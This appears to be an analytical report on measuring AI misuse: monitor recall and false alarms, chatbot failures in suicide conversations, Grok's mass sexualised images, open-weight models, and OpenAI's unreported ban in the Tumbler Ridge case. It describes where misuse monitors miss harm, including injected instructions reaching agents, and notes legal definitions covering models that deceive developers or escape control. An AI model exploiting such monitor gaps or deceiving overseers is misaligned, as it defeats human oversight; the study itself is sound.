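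However, this recall applies only to misuse that resembles the planted cases. Staff can plant only the kinds of misuse they have thought of, and they probably designed the monitor with the same kinds in mind. A seeded test is therefore good at revealing a broken process but poor at finding unknown threats. Random audits are better at finding those, because they can turn up misuse nobody expected.

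### How well monitors perform in tests

Researchers usually test monitors on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled conversations. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi built one in October from about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026). In some records, a user pursues a harmful goal through a series of requests that each look innocent. In others, harmful instructions reach the agent from outside, for example in an email it reads.

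They tested 17 monitor set-ups and allowed each to flag up to 10% of the harmless records. Most caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful records in which the user was responsible. Monitors that judged what the agent did also worked well when the instructions came from someone other than the user, but some that judged the content of the conversation did barely better than chance on those records. Two of these content-based monitors would agree with each other and miss the same cases, which makes capture-recapture fail.

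*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) tests a different kind of monitor, called a probe. This is a small program that reads a model's internal activity as the model processes each word or part of a word. The researchers, who work for the AI company Reflection AI, trained the probe to recognise harmful requests and harmful help in cybersecurity work. Their test set contained 6,282 records, just over half of them from real deployments.

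The researchers ran the probe at two settings, a strict one meant to flag at most 1% of harmless records and a looser one meant to flag at most 5%. The table shows the results on the test set. The last column applies them to the earlier example of a million conversations, of which 100 are misuse.

| Monitor | Harmful records flagged | Harmless records flagged | False alarms per real case caught |
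|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues, strict setting | 80.2% | 0.98% | About 120 |
| Alfano and colleagues, looser setting | 94.1% | 5.44% | About 580 |
| Pramod and colleagues, monitor with the highest recall in the main comparison | 95.6% | Up to 10% | Up to about 1,050 |

The table shows that gaining the last few points of recall can add many false alarms. At the looser setting, the probe would catch 14 more cases of misuse but raise about 45,000 more false alarms. The table doesn't show which monitor is best, because the researchers tested them on different records.

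The number of false alarms also depends on what people use the model for. At the strict setting, the probe flagged only 0.09% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, which were easier to tell apart from misuse than the harmless records in the main test. If a provider's traffic resembled those sessions and recall stayed the same, there would be about 11 false alarms for each real case, which reviewers could probably handle.

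A monitor meant to prevent harm also has to flag it in time. At the looser setting, the probe's first alert came before the first harmful passage in 10% of the harmful records, within it in 56%, and after it in 28%. In the other 6%, the probe never raised an alert. An alert after the first harmful passage is just as useful for counting misuse, but it may be too late to stop data theft.

Pramod and colleagues found worse timing, though they measured it differently. They counted a monitor as on time only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On the records with a harmful user, the set-ups were on time in 14% to 50% of cases. In nearly all the other cases, the first flag came too early. The researchers read a sample of these early flags and found that most concerned preparations for the harm, so many of them were reasonable warnings.

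The monitors also often flagged records in which the agent had refused to do harm. In one test, the agent refused just before what would have been its first harmful step, yet most of the monitor models flagged between 28% and 48% of these records. The researchers count these flags as false alarms. A provider might prefer to count them as attempted misuse, since the user asked for harmful help, but it would need to keep them separate from successful misuse. Otherwise, its misuse figures would rise whenever the model refused more harmful requests.

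### Why recall may be lower in real use

Synthetic conversations can be easier to classify than real ones. At the strict setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92.1% of the harmful records from their synthetic campaign but only 72.7% of those from real deployments. The gap was smaller at the looser setting (97.8% and 92.5%). The researchers had trained the probe partly on real deployment records, so a monitor trained only on synthetic ones might do worse on real conversations.

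The estimate can also depend on which model wrote the synthetic text. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026) tested a commercial system that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms. The system caught 93.6% of the harmful messages written by Claude, 89.5% of those written by Google's Gemini, and 67.9% of those written by Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen figure is based on only 28 messages, so the true share could be anywhere from 49% to 82%. Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all of the test, and a test that used only those two would have missed this possible weakness.

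The same system caught 95.1% of messages from people doing harm but only 63.6% of reports from third parties who had noticed it. Tuzhykov did not use the system's special settings for such reports, so it may do better with them. A provider that uses software to sort incoming complaints should still test the software on complaints, or it could miss the few outside reports it receives.

Benchmarks also tend to leave out the hardest cases. Alfano and colleagues used an AI model to label each passage as harmful or harmless, and excluded passages the model could not clearly label, which a live monitor would still have to handle. The labels also contain mistakes. When the researchers checked passages in harmful records that the probe had apparently flagged wrongly, many did seem to contain harm. The probe's real false-positive rate may therefore be lower than the published one, and its real recall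 remains uncertain.

A benchmark record usually contains all the relevant activity, whereas real misuse may be spread over several accounts or several companies' models. People who misuse a model also change their behaviour when a provider blocks them, which a fixed set of records can't reproduce. Pramod and colleagues accept that benchmark results probably overestimate safety, because real adversaries can always try something new.

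Even a sound measurement of a monitor's recall goes out of date as the monitor changes. During Tuzhykov's study, the vendor released a new version of its system almost every day. When he ran the same version three times on the same messages, 3.2% of them got inconsistent decisions. A provider that measured its monitor's recall in the spring should measure it again before correcting its misuse count in the autumn.

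For familiar kinds of misuse, these errors may be tolerable. If reviewers have confirmed 90 cases, a recall of 92.1% implies about 98 in total and a recall of 72.7% implies about 124. The greater danger is a kind of misuse that appears in neither the training data nor the benchmark. The monitor could miss nearly all of it, and dividing the confirmed cases by the monitor's recall on the benchmark would not reveal the missed cases.

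## Chatbot conversations about suicide and Grok's images: incident counts against measured rates

People outside an AI company cannot plant test cases in its logs or audit a random sample of its conversations. They can count the incidents that reach the news and occasionally find other data that show how often a harm happens. Mengesha and colleagues did both for chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when a user seeks support. This is a failure of the model rather than misuse, but it is one of the few AI harms with both an incident count and an estimate of how often it happens.

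### What the incident databases recorded

Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases among US users and found two full matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides, but only six of the 2025 entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Another three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three described a general pattern, for example by reporting a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters.

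The number of entries therefore rose sixfold, while individual cases tripled. The language model also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered, and the total of those estimates rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one of which was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company can thus multiply the count by thousands by publishing a statistic, even if its chatbot behaves as before.

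A second database, run by the OECD, had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Estimating the number of conversations

For the measured rate, Mengesha and colleagues relied mainly on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* points out that this is about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users.

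The researchers turned this percentage into a yearly number of failures as follows:

1. Take ChatGPT's weekly users: 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Fill in the months between with straight lines.
2. Multiply by 18%, the share of users who live in the United States.
3. Divide by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. This gives US users of all chatbots.
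4. Multiply by 0.15%, and count one conversation per person per week.
5. Multiply by the share of responses that fall short of what OpenAI wants. The researchers put this at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For January 2024, the first three steps give about 34 million weekly US users. Of these, about 50,000 a week would have a conversation about suicide or self-harm, and about 30,000 would get a poor response. By December 2025, the number of weekly users was about 243 million.

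The table repeats the calculation with rounded inputs, including 72 million US users in January 2025.

| Period | Conversations about suicide or self-harm | Share with a poor response | Conversations with a poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January–July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
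| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

The 2025 rows add up to about 12 million conversations and 4 million poor responses, which match the published totals.

The fifth step is the weakest. OpenAI measured response quality on test conversations it had chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. It warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic", but Mengesha and colleagues apply them to all traffic. If chatbots failed in 2% of ordinary conversations about suicide in 2024, the total for that year would be 80,000, not 2.4 million. OpenAI does not publish the failure rate in real conversations, only an estimate that it fell by 65% as the company introduced a better model and other safeguards.

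Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assume that poor responses fell from 60% to 8%, a drop of 87%. But clinicians who reviewed 630 responses to hard conversations about self-harm and suicide found that the newest model gave only 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the model most people had used before. A 52% drop from 60% would leave 29% of responses poor.

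The calculation also depends heavily on the 0.15% figure. OpenAI estimated it for ChatGPT in October 2025, but the researchers apply it to two full years and to every company's chatbot. They acknowledge that Character.AI, for example, is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. OpenAI also says that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the result considerably. Many of the conversations OpenAI flags may be false alarms, as with any monitor for rare events.

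Some of these errors cancel out in a comparison between years. If the true figure was 0.3% in both years, both totals would double and the percentage growth would stay the same. But if people became more willing to confide in chatbots during 2025, using 0.15% for both years would understate the growth.

### Why harm rose while harm per use fell

According to these estimates, the share of conversations about suicide or self-harm that got a poor response fell from 60% in 2024 to about 33% in 2025. The number of poor responses still rose by a factor of about 1.7, because so many more people were using chatbots that the number of these conversations tripled.

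Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating". A pattern is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use both rise, "receding" if both fall, and "concentrating" if fewer people use a system but each use does more harm. To allow for errors, they assumed each harm total could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, then simulated many combinations. The simulations gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. A factor of two is much too small an allowance for error in the number of failures, given where the 60% came from, but it may be reasonable for the change from one year to the next.

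Yearly totals can also hide a change of direction. On the same assumptions, poor responses reached roughly 650,000 in July 2025, then fell to about 130,000 in December, close to the January 2024 level. The total for 2025 was higher, but harm was no longer rising when the year ended. The researchers accept that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

The incident databases correctly showed the direction of the yearly change, but not that each conversation had become safer. Dividing the two cases from 2024 by 2.4 million also doesn't give a reporting probability, because the databases mostly record physical harm and lawsuits, whereas the estimate includes every poor response, most of which presumably did not lead to an injury.

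### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

The same method failed for two kinds of deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues first asked how many large financial firms had suffered data breaches in attacks that used AI. The telecoms company Verizon publishes yearly figures on breaches from its own investigators, police forces, insurers and others. Between the two years the researchers compared, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mainly to chance and to changes in who contributed data.

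They also lacked a reliable count of attempted attacks. At the large firms, 87% of the recorded incidents in the first year were successful breaches, and 96% in the second. Attackers surely succeed less often than that. The recorded rates are probably so high because firms deal with failed attacks themselves and never tell Verizon's sources. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, so the researchers had to assume that nearly all sophisticated attacks did.

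More information was available about the harm from investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices). The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but victims can mention AI only if they noticed it. Older surveys suggest that 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, so the number of victims may be about 20 times the number of complaints.

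But nobody knows how many deepfake scams people received. If the number of victims rose by half, each attempt became less effective if attempts doubled, but more effective if they rose by only a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, but they had only scattered figures from security companies and declined to classify the trend. They were right to decline, because readers could have mistaken a guess for a measurement when it appeared beside the other results.

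Crash rates can be estimated for self-driving cars because the law requires companies to report crashes, and the companies readily announce how far their cars have driven. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%.

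### How a news story becomes a database entry

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who send in articles for human editors to review. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote about it, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most contributors submit stories they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what a small group of people reads.

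The OECD's database is largely automated. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models classify whether the event caused harm or plausibly could have. The grouping uses a four-day window, so a death reported in March may be counted again when a newspaper covers the family's lawsuit in June. The OECD had recorded 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database 1,460. Because the two databases use such different methods, the gap is weak evidence of how many harmful events occur.

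Both databases are more likely to record sudden, dramatic harm that obviously involves AI and happens to an English speaker who can attract attention. They are poor at recording slow or scattered harm. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and eventually the lender replaces the model. Successful misuse often leaves just as little evidence.

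### Inferring a phase instead of a rate

Abraham and colleagues take a different approach to unreliable counts. During the Covid pandemic, health authorities often could not say how many people were infected, but they could judge whether an outbreak was growing or under control. The researchers propose six similar phases for AI incidents:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, though incidents may have happened.
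2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then.
3. Rapid expansion: incidents grow faster than use of the technology.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: incidents settle at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but they are less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and mild.

To find the phase, they correct the counts for reporting delays, divide by some measure of exposure, adjust for media attention and look for lasting shifts. They tested this method on the Californian self-driving cars described earlier, comparing the AI Incident Database with the mandatory collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

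Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase and treat the counts as one piece of evidence. They show how an expert could use news reports to work out when companies had entered or left the Californian market. But this is a weak test of expert judgement, because they did it themselves and already knew what the official data contained.

They also applied the method to deepfakes, for which no official record exists. The database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure from the number of stars on eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The raw count began rising sharply in 2023, but the adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

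A star is roughly a bookmark, and people can star a project without ever running it or make thousands of images without starring anything. The result held up when the researchers varied their settings, but every version relied on the stars. The recent period also met their own criteria for "endemic and mitigated", but they labelled it "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the problem at its root. They may well be right about that, but the label is then more their judgement than a finding from the counts.

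Such labels can spread quickly. The AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud a default business model in a blog post, and four days later the Guardian reported that a "study" had found fraud on an industrial scale.

### Sampling Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users through an account on the social network X. From late December 2025, users sent it a flood of requests to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could sample them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

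The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit organisation, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and early January. It used AI to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 were sexualised and 101 of the sample were sexualised images that probably showed children. Scaling up gives:

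4.6 million × 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

The same calculation gives about 23,000 images of children, with a 95% interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. Sampling adds little uncertainty to the first estimate, whose 95% interval is about 2.97 to 3.03 million. A random sample works much better here than in the earlier example of a provider that reads 20,000 conversations and finds no misuse, because sexualised images made up most of what Grok posted.

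CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters far more than sampling error. It covered any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An image of an invented woman in a bikini would count, and so would an adult's own holiday photo in swimwear that she had asked Grok to edit. The Independent reported that CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so CCDH could not tell how many images altered real people's photos without their consent. The three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and the number of misuse events among them is unknown.

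Sexualised images of children were rare in the sample, so labelling errors could badly distort the estimate of how common they are. A classifier that wrongly labelled one image in 200 as a sexualised image of a child would produce about 100 false cases in the sample, as many as CCDH found.

Two other groups took their own samples. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

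| Source | What it counted | Share of images | Share showing women |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | About 40% |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal clothing | 53% | About 43% |

The overall shares differ, but in all three sources the share showing women is around 40%. This is good evidence that the images were as common as CCDH said. None of the sources in the table measured consent, so these figures provide no evidence about it.

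Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, made a much lower estimate. It found about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December and called this conservative, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's estimate works out at 190 a minute over the whole period. The two estimates do not necessarily conflict, because Copyleaks used a narrower definition and looked only at the stream of images it had observed, on the day interest took off.

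All these samples leave out private use. X restricted image-making to paying users in early January and tightened the rules again the following week, but Conger and colleagues found that people could still generate sexual images privately on Grok's own app and website. Someone sampling X posts in February might have concluded that the problem had nearly disappeared, even if users had just moved to the app and website.

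Outsiders also need access to take samples. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms. X had also sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from the platform. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when CCDH published its estimate.

### What regulators and police heard about Grok

While Grok was posting hundreds of thousands of images a day, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, received few reports about them. On 9 January it said that reports about sexualised or exploitative Grok images had risen "from almost none to several" in the past couple of weeks. If only one in 1,000 of the three million images showed an Australian, that would be 3,000 images. Some people may have complained to X instead, and many probably never saw the image of themselves.

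Reports had been scarce before Grok too. eSafety's *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), a set of briefing notes, records 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images, apparently for the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier. Yet two websites that offered to undress people in photos had been getting about 100,000 Australian views a month. Views don't show how many images were made, so these figures don't give a reporting rate, but they make it hard to believe that 55 was close to the number of victims.

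Irish police received more reports, with 200 by mid-January according to The Irish Times' *Gardaí investigating 200 reports of alleged AI-generated child sex abuse material* (2026). By March the number had risen to 244, according to RTÉ's *Number of garda investigations into Grok AI rises to 244*, and about half concerned child sexual abuse material. Public attention had faded, and users who had moved to the private app no longer showed their images to anyone who might complain, so the increase of only 44 reports in two months does not mean that people made fewer images after January.

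Grok should have been an easy case for passive reporting. The images were public, they appeared under the chatbot's own name, and newspapers around the world covered them. Even so, these authorities received between a handful and a few hundred complaints each. Victims are probably much less likely to report a model's use in fraud, because they never see which model the criminal used.

The reports were still a useful warning and, together with news coverage and information from child-safety experts, helped prompt investigations within days. But they could not show the scale of the problem. Emails that eSafety (2026) released show that the British regulator Ofcom asked what the Australians knew, because it had to decide on its next steps within four days. Two days later, a member of the public asked eSafety to consider how much abuse material Grok was generating as well as how many complaints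 eSafety had received. CCDH's sample provided a first estimate later that month.

The incident databases also conveyed scale poorly. The OECD's entry on the Australian investigation says that reports had doubled, which sounds alarming to a reader who doesn't know that the regulator had received only several. Another OECD entry on the same episode, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), covers about three million images and calls all of them non-consensual, which CCDH had not established. Someone counting entries would give all these images the same weight as a single faulty chatbot answer.

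### Open-weight models

Grok ran on xAI's computers, so the company could have counted the images that outsiders had to sample. With an open-weight model, no provider has a log and outputs become public only if the user shares them, so researchers have to look for traces elsewhere.

Surveys can reach victims who never complained. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for non-consensual sexual deepfakes, which they think are now common enough to detect in the general population. If 1% of adults had been victims and knew it, a random survey of 5,000 would find about 50, enough to put the rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%. The same survey could not measure a harm that affects one person in 100,000, because it would probably find no real victims, and a few careless answers could outnumber any it did find. Victims also cannot report images they have never seen, and they rarely know whether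 an open model, Grok or ordinary editing software produced them. Researchers could ask people whether they have made such images, but the worst offenders have the most reason to lie.

Analysts at hotlines, which look for abuse material and take reports of it from the public, can examine the images and judge how severe they are and whether they seem to be getting worse. Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes images the British hotline found on a hidden forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok. The link to Grok came from the users, who may have been mistaken or lying. If they had named an open-weight model, no company could have checked its logs.

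A hotline's count also depends on how much its staff search. The Journal reported that a senior Irish police officer, asked why her force searched the dark web only after a complaint, said it was "down to capacity". Hotlines cannot count images that never leave the computer they were made on.

Researchers can also study the supply of models on the websites where people share them. They can count the models that seem designed for sexual images, record how often people download them and see whether the site removes them. Hugging Face, one of the main model-sharing sites, changed its terms after pressure from eSafety. The new terms require account holders to reduce the risk that people use their models to make child abuse material. A study could check whether such models became harder to find there after the change.

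It could not determine how much misuse the change prevented. Download counts, like GitHub stars, do not measure how much people use a model, and people can share copies after a site deletes the original. Dividing abuse reports by downloads would therefore not give a misuse rate.

Studies of sites that host finished deepfakes measure the harm more directly. Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. This is an actual count of published videos, but it covers only one site. Mr. Deepfakes shut down in 2025, so a measure of abuse based on its videos would have dropped to zero, even though people could still use the tools they had downloaded.

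## The Tumbler Ridge account: misuse that was detected but not reported outside the company

In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Its staff had concluded that she had broken the company's rules on violence, but they told nobody outside OpenAI. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people and herself.

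### From the ban to the disclosures

OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained how the company had handled the account in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, 16 days after the killings (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

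According to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), OpenAI had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). OpenAI's rule was to refer a user only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at the nearby school. OpenAI contacted the RCMP after learning of the attack. The public learned of the earlier ban from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public.

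O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral rule more flexible "several months ago". Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new rule if it discovered the account today, though that is easier to say knowing what the user went on to do.

Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the rule had changed and got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI changed the rule before 10 February, it could have rechecked its old bans and might have referred the account in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked for a similar recheck, covering every message the company had flagged in the past year.

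*Why are Canadians Learning About Tumbler Ridge from the United States?* (CANADALAND, 2026) points out that much of what the public knows came from journalists and prosecutors in the United States. The magazine Mother Jones, for example, described at length in September a series of ChatGPT conversations that it attributes to Van Rootselaar. In October, US prosecutors charged a man who they allege encouraged the shooter over months of messages on Discord, a chat platform. No court has tested that allegation.

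British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents in September, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). OpenAI may have sound legal reasons to resist, but outsiders can't judge whether its reviewers applied the threshold correctly unless someone independent reads the conversations.

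### Why more users would not have produced a report

Between June 2025 and the attack, a count of outside reports about this account would have been zero. The police had no referral, there was no known victim to complain, and journalists had nothing to write about. Yet OpenAI's staff had noticed at least one case of misuse, knew which model was involved, and could have called the police. Nearly every step between a misuse event and a report had succeeded.

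The earlier calculations assumed that the reporting probability s was small but above zero, which made an absence of reports about 100 million users strong evidence against widespread misuse. This reasoning can fail when a referral threshold excludes a whole class of events. If reviewers never refer users who write about violence without an imminent plan, s is zero for those users, and even a thousand such accounts produce no referrals. Calculating the upper limit of 3/(n × s) then means dividing by zero, so an absence of referrals can't show that such accounts are rare, however many users there are.

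Reviewers probably apply any rule unevenly, so a few such cases would get through. But someone outside the company could not know how many.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that most enforcement, including bans for violence, takes place directly between the company and the user, without involving the police. Reviewers escalate a limited subset of cases for deeper investigation and refer only those that meet the threshold. The number of referrals is therefore a poor guide to how many violent users OpenAI has found, and an even poorer guide to the total, which includes users it hasn't found.

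### The case for a high threshold

Many people who discuss violence with chatbots are writing crime novels, asking about the news or describing anger they will never act on. Even a very accurate system will flag many of them, because people planning a killing are so rare.

Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning to kill someone. An automated system flags 90 of the 100, along with one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 80,000 people. Reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms, but also 20% of the real cases. That leaves 72 people who are planning a killing and 800 who are not. If the company refers all of them, about 11 of every 12 referrals will be mistaken.

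A mistaken referral can bring armed police to the home of someone who was writing a novel. People might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expected the police to visit, and the chatbot could then no longer encourage them to seek help. Police who receive hundreds of weak tips may miss the strong ones.

One of OpenAI's referrals may have saved a child's life, or it may have put an innocent user in jail. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer says that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without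 ChatGPT's replies.

These are good reasons not to send every flagged conversation to the police, but they are weaker in the Tumbler Ridge case because human reviewers had already examined the account and banned it. The relevant group was therefore people banned for violence, not everyone the software had flagged. Police forces around the world could probably look at every such ban if OpenAI issues 5,000 a year, but not if it issues a million. OpenAI could make its case much stronger by publishing the number of these bans.

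A referral might not have prevented the attack. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia, which is suing the company, asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The police already knew Van Rootselaar from earlier mental health contacts. That history might have made them take a warning more seriously, or the warning might have added little to what they knew.

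The South Korean lawyer Jung Ho-seon cautions in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026) that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were or whether a report would have stopped the killings. Victims and families have brought 37 lawsuits besides the province's, alleging that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that management decided only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, but the apology is not an admission of legal liability.

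### What 200 referrals can show

OpenAI has since begun to publish a count of its referrals to law enforcement. On 30 October 2026 it reported making over 200 between July and September and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of users or conversations. It also did not say which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests. As evidence that the referrals were useful, it linked to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian farmer.

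A looser rule can multiply the number of referrals even if users behave the same way and OpenAI is no better at detecting misuse. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 accounts for violence every quarter. If it referred 2% of them under the old rule and refers 20% under the new one, referrals rise tenfold, from 20 to 200.

OpenAI also publishes the number of government requests it receives for user data. These requests start with an authority that is already interested in someone and asks the company for records, whereas a referral starts with the company. OpenAI reported 309 such requests for the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 for the first half of 2026. The increase could mean more crime involving ChatGPT, or police may have learned that chat records are worth asking for.

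The company has promised a safety report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The reports could therefore omit figures that readers need to interpret the referral count.

### What the law would capture

Since the Tumbler Ridge ban, AI companies have come under new duties to report certain incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, in Article 55, and for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, in Article 73. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how model developers can comply with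 Article 55.

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases an authority such as the police | Yes |
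| RAISE Act | Frontier developers, defined much as in California | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in New York's financial services department | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| EU Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident, such as a death to which the model led directly or indirectly | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for initial reports under the Code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since August 2025 |
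| EU Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days as a rule, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest disruptions | National market surveillance authorities | Not in practice, because EU legislators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to report the account in June 2025, even if all of them had been in force. Nobody had yet been hurt, and a user who writes about violence is not an "incident" under any of them.

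The Californian definition would not cover the killings either. Harm counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By Jung's figures, the Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured 27. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

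These conditions exclude most misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write fraud letters is directing it, so the letters would not qualify however much money the victims lost. An attack in which a hacker closely supervises the model would not qualify either. The definition also covers stolen model weights and loss of control, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, but such deception is a failure of the model and need not involve misuse.

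The EU's Article 55 is broader. If a similar attack happened in France, the developer might have to report it, and the Code of Practice would give it ten days from learning that its model was involved. But the developer would first have to accept that the model had led to the deaths, at least indirectly, and whether it did is a central dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. Article 73 would probably not apply, because an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system.

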